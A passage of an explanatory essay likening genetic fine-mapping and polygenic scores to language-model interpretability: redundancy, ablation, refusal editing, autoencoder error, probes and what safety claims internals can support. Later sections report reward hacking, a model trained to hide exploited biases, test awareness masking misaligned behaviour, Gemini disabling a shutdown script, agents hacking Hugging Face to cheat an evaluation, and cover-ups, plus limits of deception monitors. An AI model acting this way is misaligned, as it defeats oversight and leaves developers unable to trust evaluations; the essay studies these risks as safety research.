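If $r$ is 0.95, the neighbor appears to have 95% of the causal variant's effect, even though it has no effect of its own. Chance can also make the neighbor look stronger than the causal variant. If the causal variant has an expected z-score (its effect divided by the standard error) of 8, the neighbor's is 7.6, and the neighbor will have the higher z-score in about one study in ten.

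Fine-mapping is the attempt to work out which variants in a region are causal. The simplest version assumes that exactly one is, and gives variant $j$ a probability of roughly

$$P_j = \frac{e^{z_j^2/2}}{\sum_k e^{z_k^2/2}}$$

Three variants with z-scores of 7.9, 7.8 and 7.7 get probabilities of 60%, 27% and 13%. Geneticists then report a credible set, the smallest set of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Here it contains all three. A larger study can usually shrink the set, but if two variants always occur together, no sample size will separate them.

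Correlation between neighboring variants can also hide their effects. If both variants are causal, the estimated effect of variant 1 is $\beta_1 + r\beta_2$. If the true effects are 1 and −1 and the correlation $r$ is 0.9, each variant appears to have a tenth of its true effect.

Interpretability researchers who rank features by how active they are during refusals have the same problem, because many features are active together. They can separate the candidates by changing one at a time. Assuming a single cause is a worse problem, because several of the features may be causal, and any one of them may be enough to produce a refusal.

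### Genes whose effects don't add

In Labradors, one gene determines whether the dark pigment is black or brown, and another determines whether the coat contains dark pigment at all. A dog with two faulty copies of the second gene is yellow whichever version of the first it has. Geneticists use the term epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on another in this way.

Redundant genes are an extreme case. Yeast has many pairs of genes where deleting either gene does little harm but deleting both kills the cell. A biologist who deleted genes one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

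A population study can miss such a pair for a related reason. Suppose 1% of people lack a working gene A, 1% lack a working gene B, and a trait fails only in people who lack both. Among people without A, only 1% also lack B, so the average effect of losing A is 1% of the full loss. The study would record a tiny additive effect for A, although the pair is essential to the trait. This is one reason additive models can predict traits well in populations even though genes interact a great deal inside cells.

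Ablating one component of a language model at a time is even more misleading, because the rest of the network stays intact and a component with a perfect backup therefore shows no effect.

### A two-component example

Suppose a model's refusal score for a harmful request is 10, and two components contribute to it. Component A responds to dangerous words, and component B responds to harmful intent. Their outputs could combine in at least three ways.

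| How A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum of the two | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both are needed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Each adds half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Adding up the single ablations gives the right total only in the last row. We can measure the discrepancy with an interaction term, where $\Delta$ is the loss from an ablation:

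$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

It is 10 in the first row, −10 in the second and 0 in the third. The single ablations understate the components' combined effect when the value is positive and overstate it when the value is negative.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these three patterns, which they call OR, AND and ADDER gates, among the connections of GPT-2 small. They sorted connections by whether they mattered when removed from a normal run, when restored to an altered run, or both. Then they removed one or two connections to the same component. For OR gates, removing one connection did very little. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more damage than removing one for ADDER gates. This is only a partial check, because the sorting used similar interventions. But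 the gates also fit the heads' known roles. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles.

OR gates may also explain why searches for a circuit give different results. A search that removes unnecessary connections will remove one of a redundant pair, since the other is enough to produce the behavior. Which one it removes may depend only on the order in which the search tests them.

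A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over every order in which researchers could remove the components. It gives A and B 5 points each in all three rows of the table. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show whether removing A alone will stop the behavior, which is what a developer most needs to know.

Ablating components in pairs would reveal redundancy between two components, but not among three that can each perform the same function alone, because the third still works when the other two are removed. Detecting that requires testing triples, and even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has 487,344 triples of heads.

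### Components that take over

Researchers who first mapped how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object found "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup name movers, which became important when the main ones were ablated. McGrath and colleagues named such compensation the Hydra effect. In their much larger model, later components made up for about 70% of what an ablation at the middle layers removed. Part of this came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs that normally suppress the most likely word but now suppressed it less.

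In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also happens when a single head is removed, across ordinary training text. They describe it as imperfect and noisy, and it varies a good deal between heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a one-at-a-time test can miss. GPT-2 small normally prefers the right name to the wrong one by a margin of 2.57 in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Removing the three main name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, because eight backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

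They then looked for backups by measuring how much more a component $u$ matters once a main set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ absent}) - E(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present})$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when researchers remove $u$. A dormant backup has high growth, while an irrelevant component has none. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing random sets of three heads did not reveal the backups even when the damage was similar, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

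The method is promising, but researchers must already know the main set, so it can't help with a behavior for which every component has a backup and ablating any single one has no visible effect. It was also much less accurate on other tasks. The growth score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Putting a component in and taking it out

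*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that two common forms of activation patching can give very different results for the same head. Researchers can remove a head's normal activation from a normal run, or insert it into a run on an altered prompt. Inserting the strongest name mover's activation into the altered run raised the margin by 2.58, so that head is close to sufficient for the behavior. Removing it from the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29, so the head is hardly necessary.

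Heads that detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern. Inserting their activations alone does almost nothing, because the heads that would use their information are still working from the altered prompt, but removing them affects the model's output. A researcher who used only one kind of patching would miss the importance of either the name movers or the heads that support them.

Testing one group of components at a time can also mislead. The published circuit for this task contains 26 heads, and replacing the activations of all 26 lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than the sum of the two effects (6.19) and even less than the effect of replacing the circuit alone. The 118 heads help when the circuit is working, but they push toward the wrong name once the circuit's activations are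 replaced.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on how large the interaction between a component and the rest of the model can be:

$$|I| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the last factor measures how curved the later computation $\Psi$ is. If $\Psi$ were linear, the interaction would be zero.

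The formula suggests using prompts that differ as little as possible. When the researchers only swapped the two names, the two kinds of patching ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.92). When the altered prompt repeated no name, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so heads that detect repetition behave almost the same in both and seem unimportant. Two very similar prompts about deception could likewise hide a component that does the same thing in both.

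The study also found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the main heads. They seem to be ordinary contributors that earlier researchers had labeled as backups. Other backups did respond to losing the main heads, including one that normally hurts performance but began to help.

Researchers have also found large interactions between components in transformers trained on biological data. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* compared the total effect of patching with the sum of the components' individual effects. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain, and the median lower bound on the gap was about 73% of the total effect. In Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, removing the 50 attention heads that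 best matched known gene regulation did not significantly reduce the model's ability to predict what happens when a gene is switched off. Removing 20 random heads did reduce it, but only from 0.704 to 0.697 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The paper concludes that the information is spread redundantly over the network. The patching gap is better evidence of interaction, because the differences in the head-removal experiments are very small.

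### Two sets of weights that both install refusal

The results so far concern tasks such as choosing a name. For refusal, the transplant experiments found that MLP blocks interact, which suggested that testing one part at a time can mislead. Eswar and colleagues provide more direct evidence by checking whether different methods of finding the important weights find the same ones.

Their unit was a row of a weight matrix, which produces one number of the matrix's output. The procedure was as follows:

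1. Take 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and measure how strongly the model favors the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer.
2. Use an attribution method to estimate how much each row pushes toward compliance, and rank rows by how much more they do so on harmful requests. Lower the rank of rows that matter for ordinary text.
3. Set the highest-ranked rows to zero, without any retraining.

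The chosen rows therefore reduce refusal, and removing them makes the model refuse more. The researchers compared two attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the score's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

Both methods worked. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 2–49% of the harmful test requests, depending on the topic. With either method's rows removed, it refused 82–95% of those about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Yet the two methods picked mostly different rows. In every topic and all four models tested, only about 6–11% of the rows in one method's top 1% were also in the other's. That is still around ten times the overlap expected by chance.

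To check that the particular rows mattered, the researchers removed the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Topic | Share of rows removed | Refusals, LRP's rows removed | Refusals, random rows from the same layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

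Removing random rows did not install refusal, so the effect depends on which rows are removed, not just on how many are removed from each layer. However, the researchers ran this control only for LRP and only in Llama-3.1-8B, with three random sets per topic. Removing 10% of the rows also left the model unable to solve simple math problems, so the medical and legal results are weak evidence about refusal in a working model. Even the edits for hate and crime lowered math test scores by 22–34 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

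The audit shows that a consistent ranking isn't enough reason to trust a method. A ranking by average activation was nearly the same with 8 text samples as with 128, but removing the rows selected this way lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

Two nearly separate lists of rows can each install refusal, so refusal doesn't depend on one unique set of rows. This can happen even if neither list is a dormant backup. If a harmful request scores 1 unit below the threshold for refusal, and 100 rows each lower the score by 0.1, then removing any 15 of them makes the model refuse. There are more than $10^{17}$ ways to choose 15 rows out of 100, and many pairs of these sets have no row in common. A researcher who found one such set would be wrong to call it the refusal mechanism, even though the edit worked.

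Eswar and colleagues describe each edit as one of many that would suffice, and they don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique. To learn what kind of redundancy this is, researchers could remove one method's rows and then measure how much removing the other's changes the refusal score. If the effects add, the second change will be as large as when the second set is removed alone. It will be larger if both sets held back the same thing, and smaller if both belong to the same chain of steps.

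### Several circuits for one behavior

Redundancy also means that a behavior may have more than one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

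They found 85 different circuits in this network that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures for computing the answer. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, and the other checks for "A without B" or "B without A". Both procedures matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers changed its internal values to test the match. They found 159 perfect ways to map the two procedures onto the neurons.

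Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit can produce another one. "Exclusive or" is also so simple that a network's behavior gives little evidence of which procedure it uses. A language model's behavior on thousands of varied prompts should rule out more explanations, but the model also has vastly more possible circuits, too many to check. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation and instead ask whether an explanation lets them predict and control the network's behavior. A refusal circuit that met this standard would be useful, but its size would not tell us how many other circuits could produce the same behavior.

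### Training redundancy in

Developers may want some behaviors to be redundant. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to spread refusal over more heads by applying dropout to whole attention heads. Suppose that each head has a 50% chance of being off. If refusal depends on one head, it fails half the time. If any of $n$ heads is enough, it fails only when all of them are off, with probability

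$$P(\text{failure}) = 2^{-n}$$

With ten such heads, this is about one in a thousand, so training should favor redundancy.

The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 256 harmful requests and ordinary instructions, using the models' own responses as the targets. They dropped half of the attention heads during training, but only on the harmful requests. To test the result, they ranked heads by how strongly each wrote along the refusal direction and removed up to 200 of them. Before the training, removing a fairly small share of the heads made harmful answers much more common, while afterward harmful answers increased far more gradually as more heads were removed.

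The models lost little ability, dropping at most 2.5 percentage points on any of seven tests. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly in three models and rose by two points in the fourth, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse more.

This is good evidence that training can make refusal less dependent on the highest-ranked heads, but weaker evidence that refusal is now spread over many heads. The main comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety examples rather than from dropping heads. Dropping heads during training could also have made refusal depend more on the MLPs, which the test left intact. When heads can replace one another, a ranking of single heads is also a poorer guide to which ones to remove together. Comparing with the same fine-tuning without dropped heads, and running a test that also removes MLPs, would help settle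 this.

Redundancy makes a behavior easier to keep and harder to remove. If ten components can each sustain refusal, the model still refuses after nine of them fail. But if the behavior is deception, developers have to disable all ten to remove it. Even with a 90% chance of finding each component, they have only about a 35% chance of finding them all.

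## What a spread-out behavior does to safety claims based on reading internals

If ten components can each sustain deception, an inspector who has found nine of them knows a lot about how the model deceives but can't certify that it is honest. Whether this partial knowledge is enough depends on the claim it is meant to support. A mechanism claim is that researchers have found the parts that produce a behavior. An absence claim is that the model has no parts that would produce it. A detection claim is only that researchers can tell when the behavior is happening.

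Researchers can easily move from one of these claims to another without noticing. A team that finds a deception feature, switches it off and sees fewer lies has evidence for a mechanism claim. If the team then says that the model can no longer deceive, it is making an absence claim, for which it has almost no evidence.

### How spread affects each claim

When a behavior is spread across many components, a claim about its mechanism becomes longer and less complete, but not false, because researchers can make the claim about part of the behavior. For example, identifying the ten heads that write 45% of the attention heads' share of refusal in OLMo-3 is a real finding, and each further head that researchers identify improves it.

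An absence claim suffers much more. Suppose a model deceives whenever its deception score is above 5, and researchers test each of its 1,000 components with enough prompts to notice any contribution above 0.01. A single component that caused the deception alone would have to contribute 5 units, or 500 times the smallest amount they can notice, so they would almost certainly find it. But if they find nothing, the total could still be as high as

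$$1000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

which is twice what the model needs in order to deceive.

This is the worst case, in which every contribution has the same sign. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.3. But training can push many weights toward the same behavior, so researchers can't count on the contributions to cancel. To rule out a total of 5, they would have to detect contributions half as large, which takes about four times as many prompts per component. Even then, a component with a backup might show no effect.

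If researchers know which direction a behavior uses, they can take one measurement along it instead of checking each component, because that measurement adds up every contribution. But they can't compute a direction for a behavior nobody has seen, because they have no examples of it. The measurement also covers only the prompts they run. If a model has a hidden goal that affects it only when it can move money, its score may be near zero on all other prompts. A claim that a behavior is absent therefore has to cover the inputs as well as the components.

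Detection suffers least, because a monitor can add up contributions that are too small to find individually. Imagine that each of 1,000 components is slightly more active when a model deceives, by a tenth of a standard deviation of its usual variation between prompts. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies, a monitor that watched one component would be right about 52% of the time. If the components vary independently, the difference in their sum is

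$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.1 \approx 3.2$$

standard deviations, and a monitor that watched the sum would be right about 94% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the components being independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the difference would shrink to slightly less than one standard deviation, and the monitor would be right only about 68% of the time. The monitor also needs examples of deception to learn what to add up, but the number of components is not itself an obstacle.

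### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, the share of variance it leaves out is

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The part of a model that its features don't describe resembles the missing heritability of early genome-wide studies. A researcher who searches the features for deception and finds none has not searched that part.

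Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the remainder contains. They ran about 247,000 activations from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters through publicly available autoencoders and recorded the errors. They then used 150,000 of the activations to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation, and tested the formula on the rest.

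The formula predicted about half of the error vector, according to the paper's summary, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. It would have failed if the errors were noise. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a linear formula accounting for more than 90% of its variance in the summary and 70% to 95% in the detailed results. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones.

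Being able to predict the error doesn't explain it, because the formula uses all of the activation's thousands of dimensions and doesn't produce a list of concepts. Like an estimate of heritability from all common variants together, the calculation shows that there is more structure to find but not what that structure is.

The part of the error that the linear formula couldn't predict is more troubling. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, it stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided each activation used the same number of features. When they trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, it reconstructed the data less well than one trained on the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. Geneticists recovered most of the missing heritability by counting more variants of the kind they already knew. Larger autoencoders may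 similarly recover the linear part of the error, but perhaps not the rest.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this division. It compared general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialized autoencoders left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. They seem to have learned medical features that the general-purpose ones missed, leaving mostly the harder part of the error. A developer worried about one kind of behavior could likewise train an autoencoder on text related to it, but would need to know which behavior to worry about.

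### Variance is a poor guide to behavior

An autoencoder that leaves out 10% of the variance doesn't necessarily miss 10% of what matters for the model's behavior. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also measures how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructed activations replace the originals. By this measure, autoencoders for the residual stream and the MLPs generally did better than those for attention.

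The two measures can rank autoencoders differently. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced the activations of four layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia with reconstructions. The paper's new type of autoencoder explained less of the variance than the standard type, but the model predicted text better with its reconstructions. At the largest number of features reported, the prediction error was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

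*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether an autoencoder's unexplained variance is related, prompt by prompt, to how badly the separate effects of its features predict their combined effect. It used six autoencoders for a small Gemma model and three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The correlations between the unexplained variance and these prediction errors were all between −0.11 and 0.03. A measure based on how well feature effects in combination explain the model's behavior did better, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43. A developer who reports only the unexplained variance therefore says little about whether the features explain a given behavior.

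### How a small remainder can hide a rare behavior

The unexplained share is an average over ordinary text, so rare events hardly affect it. If a behavior occurs at a fraction $f$ of positions and moves the activation by a distance $a$ when it does, it adds

$$f(1-f)\,a^2$$

to the variance. Let the total variance be 1, and consider a behavior that occurs at one position in 100,000 with $a^2 = 0.25$, a large shift. It adds 0.0000025. An autoencoder could miss it completely and still explain more than 99.999% of the variance. Rare mutations with large effects explain little of the variation in a population for the same reason.

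*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers at Anthropic trained on invented documents. The documents were about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models give such recipes higher scores.

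The autoencoder in this test was trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Earlier auditors had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training text included the documents, so the idea was probably missing because it was rare in ordinary text. An auditor who searched only the generic features would have noticed the odd habits but not the reason for them.

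But a rare behavior may use common features rather than ones hidden in the remainder. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, for example, used the "toxic persona" feature. A model that deceives once in 100,000 replies might use secrecy features that are also active whenever it writes spy fiction. The remainder may also have little effect. Engels and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoder errors damaged a model more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors contained something important. In later studies, this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation toward another.

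When researchers have examples of a behavior, they can test whether it depends on the remainder, the part of the activations that the features don't capture. They replace the activations in those examples with reconstructions built from the features. If the behavior continues, it didn't need the remainder. If it stops while comparable harmless behaviors continue, it probably depended on the remainder.

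The predictable size of an autoencoder's error is useful for behaviors without examples. Researchers could find the kinds of text on which the autoencoder does worst and concentrate their other tests there. This wouldn't reveal what the autoencoder misses, but an auditor would at least know where its features are least reliable.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Geneticists can predict a person's height without knowing how most of the relevant variants work. A polygenic score multiplies each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies a person carries and adds up the results. A probe does nearly the same with the coordinates of an activation:

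$$\text{polygenic score} = \sum_j \hat{\beta}_j g_j, \qquad \text{probe score} = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Neither the score nor the probe has to identify causes. A variant is useful in the score if it is correlated with a nearby causal variant, and a coordinate is useful in the probe if it tends to change when the model deceives.

This can make both of them less accurate in a new population. The height variants that Yengo and colleagues found explain 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry but only 10–20% in other groups, so the correlation between predicted and actual height falls from about 0.63 to between 0.32 and 0.45. If height has a standard deviation of 7 cm in each group, the typical error rises from 5.4 cm to between 6.3 and 6.6 cm. Guessing the group's average for everyone would give a typical error of 7 cm, so in some groups the score is only slightly more accurate than that.

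Most of the loss seems to occur even though the biology is the same. Suppose a score uses a variant that has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with a causal neighbor. The variant captures 0.81 of the variance that the neighbor explains. In a population where the two occur together less often and their correlation is 0.5, it captures only 0.25, even though the neighbor's effect is unchanged.

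A deception probe can fail in the same way. If the deceptive replies in its training data come from role-playing prompts, the probe may detect role-play instead of deception. It would then perform well on new examples from the same source and badly on a software agent that misreports its test results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

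The evidence is mixed on whether probes trained on one kind of data work on another. In one of the clearest results, Son and colleagues' probe for safety refusals worked well on refusals due to missing knowledge, but a probe trained on missing-knowledge refusals did only somewhat better than chance on safety refusals. Because transfer in one direction doesn't guarantee transfer in the other, developers have to test a probe on the kind of data where they plan to use it.

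Understanding a probe's parts doesn't seem to solve the problem. A geneticist would expect a score to carry over better if it used the causal variants and not their neighbors. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly expected probes that use a few interpretable autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they report that this was mostly false. The features may have been easy to interpret without causing the property that the probes had to detect.

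Detectors that use no labeled examples avoid one source of the problem, because they can't learn the quirks of a training set. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons according to what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This comparison covers only accuracy, so showing an advantage on unfamiliar data would need a separate test.

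Developers are nevertheless starting to use probes at scale. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal as the model works. A monitor can use the signal whether it causes the cheating or only accompanies it, as long as the two continue to occur together.

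Goodfire's opening example shows how unusual a new case can be. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they could cheat on an evaluation. A probe trained only on examples of programs that tamper with their own tests might or might not classify this as the same behavior. Developers can check for this problem before release by leaving entire kinds of cheating out of the probe's training data and testing the probe on those.

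The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many of the techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Reading an activation as text

Probes and autoencoders both restrict what an inspector can find. A probe tests for one property that someone chose in advance, and an autoencoder has a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a whole activation in open-ended text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other uses only those paragraphs to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the text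 has to include information about the activation.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which gave the descriptions a readable style. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

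An NLA can describe a property no matter how many components contributed to it, since the activation already contains their sum. But the NLAs in the study explained 60–80% of the variance, so their descriptions miss the other 20–40%. Each description also covers only one layer and one position in the text. When the researchers edited descriptions to change a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning, they succeeded only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several positions, or may matter most at another layer.

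Anthropic used NLAs when checking Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the wrong language long before the model wrote in it, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This cause was simple to state and lay outside the network, however many components were involved. Researchers can find a root cause of this kind even when the behavior is spread across many components.

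Another case shows how the method can complement more mechanistic ones. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features supported this, showing that the model drew more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result.

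The NLA results on awareness of being tested are especially relevant to safety claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled descriptions at 50 random positions in each of the model's responses and counted the response if any description referred to a test. This happened in 16% of responses in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

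These percentages are more useful for comparisons than as estimates of how often the model recognizes a test, because checking 100 positions instead of 50 would raise them. They still change as expected. Adding a direction for test awareness to the activations raised them, and subtracting it lowered them. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged.

The method can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA method detected that suspicion. This seems to be mainly because 50 positions are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A set of descriptions without any sign of deception would therefore be weak evidence that deception is absent.

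In the audit of the model that exploited reward-model biases, an AI auditor had to discover the motive that connected the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts when it could use an NLA but not the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. Both the NLA and the autoencoder had been trained on generic text, but the NLA could describe a rare idea missing from the autoencoder's fixed list of features. However, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which already contained some knowledge of the invented documents.

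The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The researchers had chosen the earlier layer because a previous study had found a relevant feature there. When the auditor could search the documents used in the first stage of training, this worked well and the NLA added nothing.

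Some statements in the descriptions are false. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Statements were right more often when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several positions. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. The copy that writes the description is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation didn't contain. NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, at about 500 tokens of description per activation, so developers can't apply them to everything a model does.

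### What the laboratories and their critics expect

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) describes the most ambitious goal, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei set a target for Anthropic to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and bet strongly that the field would have such a scan within five to ten years.

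A scan that reveals problems would support mechanism and detection claims. People would also want to treat a clean scan as reassurance, but that would be an absence claim, which needs much better coverage. Amodei says that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If so, the search had found about 3% of them. That 3% may well include the most common and useful concepts, but a rare bad tendency is more likely to be among the rest.

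Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that researchers should not expect this kind of understanding. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can compress its behavior into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they reason, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They also cite a DeepMind team that spent months finding the components a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

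Hendrycks and Hiscott make a good argument against a complete account of a model, but it is weaker against claims about the mechanism behind a single behavior. Thousands of genetic variants influence height, and biologists still learned which pathways matter. Their point about edge cases is more important for safety, because a short explanation leaves out exceptions and dangerous behavior may be among them. This mainly threatens claims that a dangerous behavior is absent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons, which suits a spread-out behavior better, but methods based on these patterns can also miss edge cases and need the same tests on new data.

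Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a practical problem, define a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They had spent much of 2024 reducing the error in autoencoders' reconstructions of activations, but concluded that they didn't know what a lower but still nonzero error meant. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

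Their main example is Anthropic's check of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and its rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know which components produced that direction. The case also shows that behavioral tests can give false reassurance, just as a search of the internals can.

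In another example, the team explained a model's behavior without reading its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that shutdown came first, it always complied.

One commenter objected that research chosen for quick practical results can't produce the fundamental understanding that alignment may require, and that much of the field seemed to have given up on reaching that understanding. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research. They think some people should keep doing it, but that too many are already drawn to it.

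Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models into components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior.

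Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and researchers need to find out why. Reading what models write is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

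Both laboratories have moved from claims about complete mechanisms to detection and narrower questions about causes. We would expect this shift if important behaviors were spread out, but it is weak evidence that they are. The size of the models alone could put a complete account out of reach, even if each behavior depended on a few components.

### What an assurance claim would have to report

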